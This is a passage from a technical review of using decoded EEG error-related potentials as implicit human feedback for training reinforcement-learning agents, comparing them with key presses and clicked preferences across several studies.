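An ErrP that only indicates an error gives an agent little information about what to change. *Neural Value Alignment*, the method behind the deep-learning decoder from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) and Microsoft Research Asia, is designed to distinguish a person's reaction to a wrong goal from their reaction to an unexpected way of reaching the right one. The work appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics* in August 2026. An article on the Russian technology site iXBT.com, *Учёные научили ИИ получать обратную связь об ошибках напрямую из мозга человека* (2026), gives the example of a person who wants water. An assistant that brings coffee has the wrong goal, while one that goes to the tap when the person expected a bottle has the right goal but uses an unexpected method.

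KAIST calls the response to a wrong goal a *reward prediction error*, the kind of signal at the centre of Holroyd and Coles's theory. The response to an unexpected method is a *state prediction error*. In models of learning, its size is usually

1 − P(s′)

where P(s′) is the probability that the learner had given to the state that followed. If the person was 90% sure that the assistant would reach for the bottle and gave the tap 10%, going to the tap produces a state prediction error of 0.9.

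The distinction could help an assistant rule out more options after an error. For example, an assistant considering three possible goals, with three methods for each, has nine combinations to choose from. If it tries one and the decoder reads the person's reaction correctly, a plain error signal rules out only that combination, leaving eight. A reward prediction error rules out the goal and all three of its methods, leaving six. A state prediction error on its own confirms the goal and rules out only the method, leaving two.

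The researchers recorded EEG from people as they watched an AI system perform tasks. According to KAIST, the brain responded differently to wrong goals and wrong methods, and showed a third pattern when both errors occurred together. The team trained the decoder on these responses. KAIST's announcement does not describe the tasks further or say how many people took part. It also does not report the decoder's accuracy, so readers cannot tell from it how often the decoder would mistake one kind of error for the other.

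The learning results come from simulations. The simulated system kept its goal and changed its method after a state prediction error, and reconsidered the goal after a reward prediction error. When the simulated person's goal suddenly changed, it adapted faster and made fewer mismatches than systems that used only one kind of error or only the person's visible behaviour. It also adapted faster than existing approaches when some of the feedback was missing. The announcement does not say whether the feedback came from recorded EEG or from a model of a person. If it came from a model, the simulation shows that distinguishing the two errors is useful once a decoder can do it, but not that a decoder using scalp EEG can do it well enough.

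Of the systems described so far, this one comes closest to distinguishing an error from a preference, because tap water and bottled water would both quench the thirst. But a state prediction error measures what the person expected, not what they wanted, so a quicker route the person had not thought of can produce as large an error as a slower one. A system that always treats the error as a sign of a wrong method would then abandon the quicker route.

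### What a verdict of "wrong" leaves out

The robot arm with the panel had four possible moves, so a detected error on one left three candidates. An arm moving freely through space has unlimited alternatives. The EEG might also indicate which alternative is better. In the 2010 experiment with five positions, the decoder could distinguish errors to the left from errors to the right, with about 90% accuracy for one person and over 80% for the other. This would help if the signal reflected where the person wanted the robot to go. But the brain also responds differently to things on the left and right of the visual field, so the decoder may only have detected where the robot was, which is information the software already had.

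An error signal would also be more useful if it showed how bad the error was. For the same two people, the decoder separated large errors from small ones with about 70% and 60% accuracy. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe two later attempts that failed. In one, four people watched a robot arm reach for areas coloured to show the target, small errors and large errors, and they knew in advance how serious each error was meant to be. The decoder distinguished errors from correct movements 80% of the time but could not tell small errors from large ones. In the other, Spüler and Niethammer made a cursor veer off course by 45, 90 or 180 degrees and did not find the larger responses they had expected for larger angles. The decoder's probability measures its confidence that an error occurred, not the error's severity, so even a trivial error can get a probability of 0.95.

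A signal that only marks behaviour as wrong also cannot rank two acceptable behaviours. Someone who is comfortable with a robot arm passing a glass at a distance of 10 or 15 centimetres may still prefer the shorter path, and could show that directly by clicking on it.

Other brain signals might carry more information about value. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region on the lower inner side of the frontal lobes whose activity reflects the value of an action a person has chosen. Some of this valuation happens automatically, so in principle it could serve as implicit feedback. The paper finds little research that uses such signals to train agents, and activity from a region that deep would be hard to isolate with scalp electrodes.

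## What does the method assume about the signal, and do the assumptions hold?

Penalising an agent for every detected ErrP makes sense only if the person watching knows what the agent should do, pays attention and reacts at a predictable moment. The reaction must indicate that the agent did something wrong, rather than something unusual, and the absence of a reaction must also be informative. None of this can change during training.

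### Does the observer know what is right?

An ErrP reflects the person's opinion of a move, which may be mistaken. If someone wrongly believes that a move is an error, even a perfect decoder will penalise the agent for a correct move. The person will probably keep that belief, so averaging over repeated trials won't remove the mistake.

Most people can see at once which way to go in a small grid game, but surgery is harder to judge. In *Evaluating robotic actions*, Lingelbach, Rips and colleagues (2025) showed 16 people with no surgical experience 1,000 clips of a robot arm practising cuts on a model torso. The robot held a rod instead of a scalpel and had to press it hard enough against the right place on a marked organ. Beginners would have struggled to judge the pressure from a video, so the researchers fitted the organs with lights that went out when the robot pressed correctly.

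The lights let beginners do the task, but they also made an observer unnecessary, because the same equipment could reward the robot directly. The method would be more useful with surgeons, who might recognise a bad cut that no sensor measures. Lingelbach and colleagues recommend testing medical students and physicians next.

### Does the observer notice?

Poole and Lee argue that people can give feedback through brain signals without making it their main concern, though they add that some focus is always necessary. The amount depends on how visible the mistakes are. In *Brain‐Computer Interface Training Fosters Perceptual Skills to Detect Errors* (2026), people used a joystick to steer a cursor in a straight line. In half of the trials, the software rotated the cursor's path by 3, 6, 9 or 12 degrees partway through. One group of 16 people reported after each trial whether they had noticed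 a rotation, so the researchers could compare the brain's response to the same error when people noticed it and when they missed it. The table gives the size of the error positivity (Pe), the later, positive part of the ErrP.

| Rotation | Trials in which people missed it | Pe when noticed (microvolts) | Pe when missed (microvolts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 degrees | 63% | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| 6 degrees | 21% | 1.46 | 0.43 |

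The screen showed the same rotation in both cases, so the difference must come from the person. The difference matters for decoding because the study's decoder relied mainly on the Pe. Of the nine time features that carried significant weight, seven fell in the Pe's time window and none in the window of the earlier negative peak. A decoder of this kind will therefore miss many of the errors that the person misses. The participants were steering the cursor and looking for rotations, so someone who only watches an agent would probably miss more.

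Practice can make small errors easier to see. A second group of 16 did the same task for five days with EEG-based feedback. They saw a green circle when the decoder classified the trial correctly and a red cross when it did not. The share of 3-degree rotations they noticed rose from 31% to 53%. In the first group, which was told only whether its answers were right, that share fell from 50% to 37%. At 6 degrees, the share rose from 72% to 90% with EEG feedback and from 69% to 77% without it.

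The two groups started from different levels at 3 degrees, and no comparison group received fake EEG feedback, so part of the gain may come from other differences in the feedback. Still, the result suggests that people may need training before they can teach an agent to make precise movements.

Lapses of attention make the feedback less reliable even when the errors are obvious. Suppose a person watches only half of the moves, at random, and the decoder performs as it did in Maze. On the unwatched moves, its only detections are false alarms, so its overall sensitivity falls from 0.73 to about 0.52. The agent then needs about 40 views of a right move and a wrong one to distinguish them as reliably as it could with nine views from an attentive person.

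An inattentive person may also react to something other than the agent. A phone that lights up at the wrong moment could produce a response that the software mistakenly attributes to the agent. Poole and Lee suggest tracking the person's gaze to check whether they were looking at the agent and which part of the scene they were looking at.

Even an attentive person may not care much about the result. In the surgical study, the average EEG showed no typical observation ErrP. Lingelbach and colleagues suggest that the Pe may have been absent because mistakes had no consequences for the viewers, and that the effort of checking position, length and pressure may have weakened the earlier response.

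### Which mistakes are easiest to read?

The decoder in Maze was slightly more accurate on steps to a wrong square (77%) than on failures to move (72%). Xu and colleagues report no significance test for this difference, but steps to a wrong square made up 37 of the 71 errors and nine of the ten that were decoded most accurately. If the type of error made no difference, nine or more of those ten would be steps to a wrong square only about 1% of the time.

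Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that some errors matter more to people and produce a more noticeable response. How visible the errors are could also explain it. When the agent walks into a wall, the piece doesn't move and the game shows only a quick blink, which is easier to miss than a step in the wrong direction.

For the average person, the standard deviation of accuracy was also 0.14 across right moves and twice that across wrong ones. Xu and colleagues conclude from this that noticing an error is a matter of degree. Part of the difference could be due to chance if the agent repeated each right move more often than each wrong one.

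Chance alone should produce a spread of about 0.04 across right moves after averaging over the twelve people. The actual spread was 0.07 for right moves and 0.13 for wrong moves. The size of the agent's average penalty therefore partly reflects how easy a mistake is to see.

### When does the error happen?

Even when the software has the exact time of an error, the delay before an observer's response varies. According to *Disentangling the impacts of outcome valence and outcome frequency*, studies of people watching others' errors have found the negative peak 200 to 350 milliseconds after the error and the positive peak 250 to 500 milliseconds after it.

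With gradual movements, the start of the error is uncertain too. The surgical clips lasted 1.5 seconds, and the researchers measured time from the start of each clip because they could not say when a viewer would first see that a cut was going wrong. A robot might begin well and then press too lightly. The brain's responses to good and bad clips differed from about 440 milliseconds until almost the end of the two-second recording. Lingelbach and colleagues compared decoders that used different parts of the recording.

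| Part of the recording (milliseconds after the clip began) | AUC |
|---|---|
| 0–700 | 0.60 |
| 700–1,350 | 0.58 |
| 1,350–2,000 | 0.67 |

The best results came from the end of the clip and the half-second after it, when viewers had seen nearly all of the action. This timing looks more like a judgment of the whole action than a quick reaction to a mistake. It's hard to be sure, because a light going out partway through a clip could also produce a late difference in the EEG.

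Late signals can still train a robot, but they weaken the argument that an ErrP identifies which move to penalise. At Xu and colleagues' pace of one move every 1.5 seconds, the next move would begin before the most informative part of the recording ended. Lingelbach and colleagues propose using eye movements to find when a viewer notices a problem.

People can also react before an error happens. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe a game in which players steered a cursor around falling blocks. The first negative peak in the players' brain signals came 2 milliseconds after a collision, which is too soon to be a response to it, so the players had probably seen the collision coming. Poole and Lee note that researchers have barely explored how to match such anticipatory feedback to the right event. If a robot is heading for an obstacle, the feedback may penalize its latest movement when the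 decision that caused the problem came several movements earlier.

### What does the absence of an ErrP mean?

Poole and Lee explain that the software can treat the absence of an ErrP as either no feedback or approval. In most of the experiments they review, it is treated as approval. In one, a simulated robot arm had to find the middle one of five objects. It received −0.5 or −1 for an error, depending on the error's severity, and +1 if the decoder found no ErrP.

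A calculation with the Maze rates shows what difference this makes. Suppose every alarm gives a reward of −1 and the agent keeps a running average of the rewards for each move, ignoring future rewards. If the person never notices a particular wrong move, it triggers only false alarms. After many views, the averages are:

| If there is no alarm | Right move | Wrong move with the usual sensitivity | Wrong move that nobody notices |
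|---|---|---|---|
| Approval: reward of +1 | +0.40 | −0.46 | +0.40 |
| No feedback: reward of 0 | −0.30 | −0.73 | −0.30 |
| No feedback: average left unchanged | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Like a larger penalty, approval widens the gap between right moves and noticed mistakes without reducing the number of views needed. But approval also changes how a move compares with untried moves, whose values start at zero. A wrong move that nobody notices soon has a higher value than every untried move, so the agent has little reason to look further. If the reward is 0 instead, the value of every move the agent tries eventually falls below zero, so the agent goes on to try the others. Approval also has the drawback, described earlier, of letting an agent collect rewards by prolonging the task.

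The last row shows why the software must also update the average when there is no alarm. If it updates only after an alarm, every update pulls the average towards −1. The average for wrong moves gets there sooner, but false alarms eventually bring the average for right moves down to the same value.

The absence of an ErrP is weaker evidence of a right move when mistakes are harder to see. With the Maze rates, no alarm is 2.6 times as likely after a right move as after a wrong one. That ratio would fall to 1.3 for mistakes as hard to see as the 3-degree rotation, which people noticed 37% of the time, if the decoder flagged 73% of the mistakes people noticed and 30% of those they missed. No alarm would then be very weak evidence that the move was right, yet a fixed reward of +1 would be the same in both cases.

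### Wrong or just rare?

Errors are usually less common than correct actions, so a response to rare events can look like a response to errors. The best-known response to rare events is the P3, or P300, a large positive peak about 300 milliseconds or more after the event. Psychologists typically produce it by showing people many identical stimuli and occasionally a different one, the "oddball".

The P3 resembles the Pe, and *Error Awareness and Salience Processing in the Oddball Task* describes a view that the two reflect similar processes. On this view, oddballs and errors both matter to what the person is doing and call for a change of action, so the P3 and the Pe could be part of a general reaction to significant events.

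To separate error from surprise, researchers need correct actions that are as unexpected as errors. In *Effects of trait empathy and expectation on the processing of observed actions*, observers watched another person answer questions, sometimes knowing that the person had been misled. They would not expect a misled person to answer an easy question correctly. Among observers who had developed strong expectations, the largest negative brain responses followed the least expected events, which were both these correct answers and errors on easy questions by people who had not been misled. According to the study, the response reflects what the observer expected rather than whether the other person made an error.

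*Slip or fallacy?*, a study of pianists, describes a similar finding from earlier work in the same line of research, in which expectations could completely account for the apparent difference between responses to other people's errors and to their correct actions. This is a problem for Holroyd and Coles's theory. The theory needs a signal that distinguishes bad surprises from good ones, and a response that is equally large for both measures only the size of the surprise.

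An event can also be rare without being surprising. In *Do Rare Stimuli Evoke Large P3s by Being Unexpected?*, people predicted which stimulus would come next. Rare stimuli produced large P3s even when people had predicted them, while the response to frequent stimuli depended on the prediction. An observer might therefore react to an agent's unusual move even after learning to expect it now and then.

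Other researchers have tried to use the P3 as positive feedback. Poole and Lee describe work by Wirth and colleagues, who could distinguish the response to a simulated robot moving towards its goal from the response to the robot reaching it. A genuine sign of approval would remove the need to guess what the absence of an ErrP means. But if a similar peak can follow success, error or an oddball, the software needs another way to distinguish them.

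Some results from agent training are hard to explain by rarity alone. Iturrate and colleagues' robot arm chose its moves at random at first, so no direction was rarer than another. The arm still learned, which suggests that people compared its moves with the target they had in mind. In the joystick study, half of the trials contained a rotation. Noticed rotations produced a larger Pe than missed ones of the same size, although both were equally rare.

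"Expectation" can mean what the agent usually does or what it should do, and most experiments do not separate the two. In many calibration sessions, the agent makes mistakes only 20% of the time, so the decoder may learn to detect rare moves rather than mistakes. Researchers could test this by including correct moves that are just as rare, such as an unusual but equally short route. Neural Value Alignment aims at a similar distinction.

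### Does the same move always get the same verdict?

If the response depends on what people expect of a particular agent, the same mistake should produce a larger response once the agent has become reliable. *Learning From the Slips of Others* provides some evidence for this. People watched algorithms that made errors either rarely or often, and their Pe was larger when a reliable algorithm made an error. The earlier negative peak did not differ significantly, perhaps because it is small in observers and hard to measure. Even so, a change in the Pe alone is enough to affect a decoder that depends on it.

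People who give explicit feedback also adjust their standards. Poole and Lee describe experiments by MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), who showed people a series of good, average and bad policies. People's feedback on a policy depended on which ones they had already seen. Trainers praised an imperfect action when it was an improvement and criticised it once the agent could do better. They also gave less praise for a good action as it became routine.

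MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning method around this, called COACH, which treats feedback as an estimate of the *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the agent's average return from state s under its current policy. The advantage is positive when the action is better than the agent's usual behaviour. If ErrPs also depend on the agent's current behaviour, they might seem to fit this method better than one that treats each verdict as a fixed reward.

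A made-up example shows where the comparison fails. An agent can take three routes, worth 0, 5 and 10. Early in training, it takes the worst route 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time, so its average return is 1.5. Later, it takes the best route 90% of the time and the middle one 10% of the time, so its average return is 9.5. Suppose the observer's surprise at a route is 1 minus the probability that the agent takes it.

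| Route | Advantage early | Advantage later | Surprise early | Surprise later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst (0) | −1.5 | −9.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Middle (5) | +3.5 | −4.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Best (10) | +8.5 | +0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The advantage of the middle route changes from positive to negative as the agent improves, but the surprise it causes stays the same. More seriously, the two better routes cause the most surprise early in training, so if the software treated surprise as a penalty, it would discourage the agent's first improvements. Later, the worse routes are more surprising, and the signal could help keep the agent from returning to them.

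Real observers also know the goal, so they probably don't react to surprise alone. The robot arm's success from a random start suggests that the problem is not always serious. An ErrP probably depends on the agent's current behaviour, but there is little evidence that its sign changes as the advantage's does. Giving the agent +1 whenever there is no ErrP does not imitate the advantage, because that reward stays the same as good behaviour becomes routine, while the advantage shrinks.

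Changing expectations also make old feedback unreliable. Poole and Lee report that TAMER, an earlier method by Knox and Stone that learns to predict the trainer's feedback, tends to forget and to generalise badly because similar situations receive different feedback at different times. A reward model fitted to ErrPs could have the same problem if its training data mixed responses to a clumsy agent with responses to a skilled one. A direct test would be to show a person the same recorded move twice, once after a run of poor play and once after a run of good play.

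### Does the signal stay the same?

The best-known evidence that these assumptions hold is Chavarriaga and Millán's finding that ErrPs remain stable for months. In *EEG error-related potentials encode magnitude of errors and individual perceptual thresholds*, Iwane, Sobolewski and Chavarriaga (2023) tested 16 people over three sessions in which a cursor's path occasionally rotated. Each person's decoder transferred well from one session to another. Its output also scaled nonlinearly with the size of the error, and the shape of that curve predicted how large a rotation the person needed to notice it.

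That result may explain why Spüler and Niethammer found no larger responses to larger angles. They used rotations of 45 degrees or more, which everyone can see. Between 3 and 12 degrees, a larger rotation also makes the person more likely to notice it.

Decoding may vary within an hour even when waveforms are similar from one month to the next. Poole and Lee point out that EEG can change even between trials, as background brain activity and outside interference vary. Fatigue is also a concern in long sessions. Viewers in the surgical study judged 1,000 clips, but the study did not test the effect of fatigue.

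Practice can also change the signal, sometimes for the better. In the joystick study, the Pe after 6-degree rotations grew from 0.9 to 1.5 microvolts over five days, in both groups. The decoders in the group with EEG feedback also became more accurate across sessions.

The signal may also change during training, because the agent makes fewer mistakes as it learns, and Poole and Lee cite evidence that the frequency of errors alters the average ErrP. A decoder calibrated on frequent errors may therefore receive a different signal by the end of training. If rarer errors produce larger responses, the decoder could detect a larger share of them, but this would not help much. When only 5% of moves are wrong, even catching every error would raise the share of alarms that are correct only from 11% to 15% at the false-alarm rate from Maze.

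Some decoders keep adjusting to new data as the signal drifts. To adjust reliably, they need labels showing which new epochs followed errors. Researchers have these labels during calibration, but once the agent is learning a task that nobody has specified, the decoder can learn only from its own classifications. It could then reinforce its own mistakes, unless the person occasionally confirmed a classification by pressing a button.

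## How does the method compare with clicking?

Only a few experiments have compared brain signals with judgements that people gave by hand. Luo and colleagues' work is the closest to clicked preferences, but it is unclear what baseline they used for their 15.21% gain in efficiency. The other experiments used key presses or ratings.

### Labelling every move with a key

Xu and colleagues tested how well people could judge a moving agent with a keyboard. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), an earlier version of *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, describes the online study, which had 281 responses. People watched an agent cross a maze and pressed a key to label each move right or wrong. The agent was right 80% of the time and moved at one of three speeds. At each speed, the researchers excluded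 between 22 and 44 users who had not paid attention. The table shows the remaining users' results for the slowest and fastest speeds, next to the average decoder results from Maze.

| Source of the labels | Time per move | Right moves labelled correctly | Wrong moves labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key presses, online | 0.5 seconds | 56.4% | 21.6% |
| Key presses, online | 1.5 seconds | 74.1% | 53.4% |
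| Decoded EEG, 12 people in a laboratory | 1.5 seconds | 70% | 73% |

People also disliked the faster speeds. Their average comfort rating fell from 5.4 at 1.5 seconds per move to 3.9 at 0.5 seconds, and they preferred a pace of 1.5 to 3 seconds.

Xu and colleagues conclude that ErrPs are superior to key presses. At 1.5 seconds per move, the decoder caught many more of the wrong moves but was slightly less accurate on the right ones. If 80% of an agent's moves were right, the decoder would label 70.6% of all moves correctly and key presses would label 70.0% correctly. The decoder's advantage on wrong moves still matters if the agent learns from penalties, since those are the moves it has to stop making.

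The key-press figures do not distinguish between pressing the wrong key and pressing nothing. At 0.5 seconds per move, 78.4% of the wrong moves got the wrong key or none. If all of those had been wrong keys, people would have marked 78% of the wrong moves as correct, but only 56% of the correct moves. People would not get the moves backwards like this, so many of the failures must have been missing presses, or presses so late that the software counted them towards the next move.

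A missing press does less harm than a wrong one, because the software can detect it and skip the move. The decoder, by contrast, labels every epoch, and most experiments treat the absence of an ErrP as approval. Applying the same rule to the keyboard would make the task much easier. People would press a single key for "wrong" and do nothing otherwise, so with this agent they would need to press it for one move in five. They would still miss some wrong moves, but right moves they had no time to label would count as correct.

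The two sets of figures also come from different people in different conditions. The EEG came from volunteers in a laboratory with researchers nearby, while the key presses came from people at home whose attention nobody could check. Xu and colleagues recorded EEG only at 1.5 seconds per move, so there is no evidence that a decoder would do better than the keyboard at 0.5 seconds. The decoder would probably have trouble at that speed too, because each 800-millisecond epoch would overlap with the response to the next move.

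The researchers chose to impose the time pressure. A person with a keyboard can slow the agent down, pause it or judge a recording. Christiano and colleagues' raters compared short clips at their own pace, taking three to five seconds per answer. The key-press study shows that people are poor at labelling a stream of moves in real time, which is a good reason not to collect explicit feedback that way.

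### The same robot task with a keyboard and with EEG

In *Combining brain-computer interfaces with deep reinforcement learning for robot training*, Vukelić, Bui and colleagues (2023) used the two kinds of feedback to train a simulated robot arm on the same task. The arm had to carry a yellow block to a red one without hitting a wall or itself. It could move left, right, forwards, backwards, up or down. Three people gave feedback through an EEG cap, and three others pressed "y" for a correct move and "n" for an incorrect one. Each person provided 1,000 labels.

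As in Akinola and colleagues' experiment, the researchers used the labels to train a small network that guided the robot's early exploration. This guidance faded out over the first 125,000 steps, and a sparse reward took over. To imitate a noisy decoder, the researchers had each keyboard user train a second network while the program reversed 30% of the answers.

A failed attempt scores 0, and a successful one scores between 0 and 1, depending on how direct the route was. An arm that takes 20 steps when 10 were enough scores 0.5. The table shows the average over ten training runs, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets.

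| Feedback | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | 0.653 (0.620–0.679) | 0.618 (0.577–0.655) | 0.628 (0.589–0.658) |
| Keyboard, 30% of answers reversed | 0.691 (0.666–0.715) | 0.475 (0.264–0.658) | 0.674 (0.594–0.724) |
| EEG (different people) | 0.587 (0.570–0.606) | 0.332 (0.137–0.539) | 0.603 (0.459–0.693) |

With the sparse reward alone, the robot scored 0.228 (0.053–0.405). It averaged 0.63 with keyboard feedback, 0.61 with keyboard feedback with reversed answers, and 0.51 with EEG feedback, so all three kinds of feedback seem to have helped.

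In the study by Vukelić and colleagues, every keyboard user did better than every EEG user. Robots trained with the keyboard also started reaching the goal earlier, although at first they took long routes. The researchers found no significant difference at the end of training, and call the performance with EEG comparable to that with explicit feedback. But with only three people in each group, even the most one-sided result possible would give a p-value of 0.10 in a two-sided rank test, so the study could hardly have found a significant difference between people, however large the real one was.

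The final score is also a crude measure of feedback quality. For two of the three keyboard users, the robot did slightly better when the program reversed 30% of their answers. Presumably even a poor guide was enough here, as it was for Akinola and colleagues. If almost a third of the labels can be wrong without lowering the score, we can't infer much about the quality of the EEG labels from the similar scores for EEG and keyboard.

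Strangely, the person whose decoder was close to guessing had the highest score of the three. The decoders' AUCs were 0.77, 0.65 and 0.53, in the order of the table. Vukelić and colleagues tested each decoder on only 60 movements, which gives an AUC near 0.5 a standard error of about 0.075, so the third decoder may have been better than it looked. A guide may also help even when its labels are nearly random, perhaps by making the robot explore more consistently. That would not fit Akinola and colleagues' experiment, where the robot learned nothing from the two weakest decoders. Vukelić and colleagues did not test a guide trained on scrambled labels, which could have settled the question.

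The task also required little judgment. Before each movement, a green arrow showed the correct direction, computed by a search program, and people only had to notice whether the arm followed it. The program could have supplied the same labels without them. The arrow made the comparison between keyboard and EEG cleaner because everyone agreed on the right answer, but the results don't show how well either method would work if people had to decide for themselves which movements were correct.

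### Ratings and EEG from the same people

*Neuroadaptive haptics* (2025) tested both kinds of feedback on the same eight people, which avoids one weakness of the other two comparisons. Wearing a virtual-reality headset and a glove that could vibrate, they picked up an object and moved it to a marked place. The object always changed colour when they grasped it. The software could add a sound, a vibration or both, and an agent had to learn which of the four versions best matched what the person expected from the real world.

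In one block, people rated each trial with a slider, and the agent used the rating as its reward. In the other, there was no slider, and the agent used the output of an EEG decoder, scaled from 0 to 1. The agent stopped after picking the same version five times in a row. The researchers counted its choice as correct if it was the version the person had rated highest on average in an earlier block.

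The agent was correct for three of the eight people with ratings and for two with EEG. It was correct with both kinds of feedback for only one person, and with neither for four. An agent that stopped at a random version would be right for two people in eight on average, and for three or more about a third of the time. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that the agent learned from either kind of feedback, so it can't show which is better.

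The researchers predicted that the agent would need the same number of trials with either kind of feedback, and they defined any difference smaller than five trials as equivalent. The average difference was exactly zero, but it varied so much between people (a standard deviation of 11.6 trials) that they could not rule out a real difference of five trials in either direction.

Explicit feedback also had problems. For two of the four versions, people's ratings rose over time although nothing had changed. People had to grab the slider in mid-air and drag it from the centre after every trial, and the researchers suspect that tired arms made the ratings less varied. Asking people to choose between two versions would have avoided the slider and might also have been less sensitive to the drift, since a general rise in ratings affects both versions alike.

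The decoder was right about 70% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases a decoder finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct, was 0.8. This is a less impressive score than it seems, since a decoder that always answers "positive" gets 0.67 when the two classes are equally common. The decoder used EEG from after people grasped the object to separate trials they had rated above their median from those they had rated below it, so the signal was not strictly an ErrP. People gave the vibrating version the highest ratings on average, so the decoder may have partly detected the brain's response to feeling a vibration.

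Each person first had to rate 140 trials by hand to train the decoder. An agent typically stopped after 25 to 30 trials, so the EEG condition depended on about five times as many ratings as the rating condition. The researchers also worked out each person's favourite from those 140 ratings, so they knew it before the agent started searching. Decoding could save effort only if the same decoder were then used to tune many other settings.

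### How much does one answer tell the agent?

A noisy answer that takes the person no effort may still be worth having, depending on how much information it gives the agent. Information theory measures this in *bits*. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. An unreliable answer leaves some doubt, so it carries less than one bit.

The following figures are arithmetic, not experimental results. Suppose that a move is equally likely to be right or wrong. With sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f, one verdict carries

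H((s + f) / 2) − [H(s) + H(f)] / 2

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty, in bits, about something that happens with probability p. The first term is the uncertainty about whether there will be an alarm. The second is the part of it that is mere decoding noise, because it remains even for someone who knows whether the move was wrong.

With the Maze rates of 0.73 and 0.30, this gives 0.999 − 0.861, or about 0.14 bit per epoch. A click that is right 95% of the time has s = 0.95 and f = 0.05, which gives about 0.71 bit. One click therefore provides about as much information as five epochs. If only one move in five is wrong, a click provides about 0.49 bit and an epoch about 0.09 bit, so the ratio hardly changes.

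Five epochs match one click only if they come from different moves. Repeated views of the same move are partly redundant, so five of them provide about 0.5 bit rather than 0.7. If the decoder's mistakes are independent, nine or ten views of a move match one click about it.

EEG makes up some of the difference by collecting feedback faster. At one move every 1.5 seconds, a decoder produces 40 judgments a minute, which carry between 5 and 6 bits in total. A person who takes three to five seconds per answer clicks 12 to 20 times a minute, for a total of between 9 and 14 bits. Clicking therefore provides about twice as much information per minute, compared with about five times as much per answer.

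This comparison depends on the 95% figure, which Christiano and colleagues assumed for clear cases rather than measured. In Xu and colleagues' study, people with a keyboard did far worse. If all their failures at 1.5 seconds per move were wrong keys, each move yielded about 0.06 bit, less than half as much as an epoch. If all the failures were missing presses, each move yielded about 0.66 bit, nearly five times as much. The published percentages are compatible with either extreme, so they cannot show that a decoder gives an agent more information than a hurried key press does.

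Comparing bits from clicks and epochs is also difficult because an epoch gives evidence about whether one move was wrong, whereas a click shows which of two stretches of behaviour someone judged better as a whole. For example, two clips of ten moves each might be identical in quality except that the first contains one wrong move. Someone who spots it can choose the second clip with a single click. Software could try to make the same choice from the EEG by counting the alarms in each clip. At the Maze rates, the first clip would produce 3.4 alarms on average and the second 3.0. This difference is so small compared with the random variation that a count over all twenty epochs would pick the better clip only about 58% of the time, making it much less reliable than one click from someone who spotted the error.

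EEG has the advantage over clicking if the agent must learn which move to avoid, because the click doesn't show which of the ten moves was wrong.

The number of bits an agent needs therefore depends on what it has to learn. Counting one click as five epochs makes sense only when both measure the same judgment about the same move, as in the keyboard studies.

### Effort, set-up and access

Besides sparing people work, ErrPs might capture judgements that are hard to express. Kim and colleagues point out that a person may find a robot's behaviour strange without being able to say why, and suggest that brain activity could reveal this impression. This is a good argument for using ErrPs instead of explanations or precise scores, but a weaker one for using them instead of clicks, because people can click on the clip that seems less strange without explaining why.

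People also have to do more for an EEG decoder than sit and watch. Vukelić and colleagues asked participants to avoid blinking, moving their eyes and grinding their teeth outside the breaks as far as possible. Akinola and colleagues list keeping the observer engaged as one of the method's open problems. A person who is clicking can rest between answers without spoiling the data, but a decoder keeps classifying the EEG when the observer's mind wanders. None of the three comparisons reports how tired people became with each method. Xu and colleagues' comfort ratings come from people who were pressing keys, so they cannot show that watching with electrodes on is more comfortable.

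The method's clearest disadvantage is its set-up. Akinola and colleagues fitted 64 electrodes and recorded about 600 labelled moves per person before any teaching began. If nobody can write a program to identify the correct moves, Wang and colleagues suggest that an expert or the observer label them instead. The observer might then have to judge 600 moves explicitly, which is the work the method is meant to avoid. Christiano and colleagues trained agents on simulated robot tasks with about 700 comparisons each, so the same effort could have gone into training the agent directly. The set-up is easier to justify if one calibration works for many tasks or for months of use. In her thesis, Kim notes that many systems need calibration for each user, which makes the method hard to scale.

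Better hardware could shorten the preparation. In a separate experiment, Vukelić and colleagues compared conventional electrodes, which need conductive gel, with dry ones. Nine people wore the gel system and seven others wore the dry one. Each person watched the simulated arm make 500 movements, a fifth of which were wrong. The table gives the average AUC for the two best decoders.

| Electrodes | EEGNet | Decoder based on Riemannian geometry |
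|---|---|---|
| Gel, 64 channels | 0.911 | 0.875 |
| Gel, 16 channels | 0.910 | 0.853 |
| Dry, 20 channels | 0.836 | 0.754 |

With EEGNet, cutting the gel system from 64 channels to 16 made no difference to performance, and fewer channels make the cap easier to put on. Performance was about 0.07 lower with dry electrodes than with gel, though the groups were small and consisted of different people.

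EEGNet's scores may be too high. With 64 channels, it had an AUC of 0.911 on both its training data and the data held back for testing. All the other decoders did clearly better on their training data than on their test data, as expected. Techniques that prevent a network from memorising its examples could narrow this gap, but so could letting the test data influence training, for example by using them to decide when to lower the learning rate. In the live experiment with the keyboard, which used the dry system, the average AUC was only 0.65.

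The case for brain signals is strongest when the person has no convenient way to answer. Xu and colleagues mention driving and the rehabilitation of people with disabilities. Someone who cannot press a key may still be able to choose between two clips by speaking, using a switch or moving their eyes, so ErrPs would matter most to people who find all of these slow or impossible. These people would still have to see and follow what the agent does, and they could not easily label the calibration data by pressing keys. The comparisons above did not include such users.

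| | Decoded ErrP | Click or key press |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | One verdict per move, usually every 1.5 seconds; the decoder needs most of a second of EEG after the move | Three to five seconds to compare two clips; many moves go unlabelled or mislabelled when people must keep up with a fast agent |
| Accuracy | In Maze, 73% of wrong moves and 70% of right ones; 55% to 75% of all moves for Akinola and colleagues | At 1.5 seconds per move, 53% of wrong moves and 74% of right ones; an assumed 95% for a clear choice between clips |
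| Effort | No deliberate response, but constant attention and little blinking | A decision and a movement for every answer, with rests whenever the person likes |
| Set-up | A cap with about 16 to 64 electrodes and typically 400 to 600 labelled moves per person | A keyboard or screen and brief instructions |
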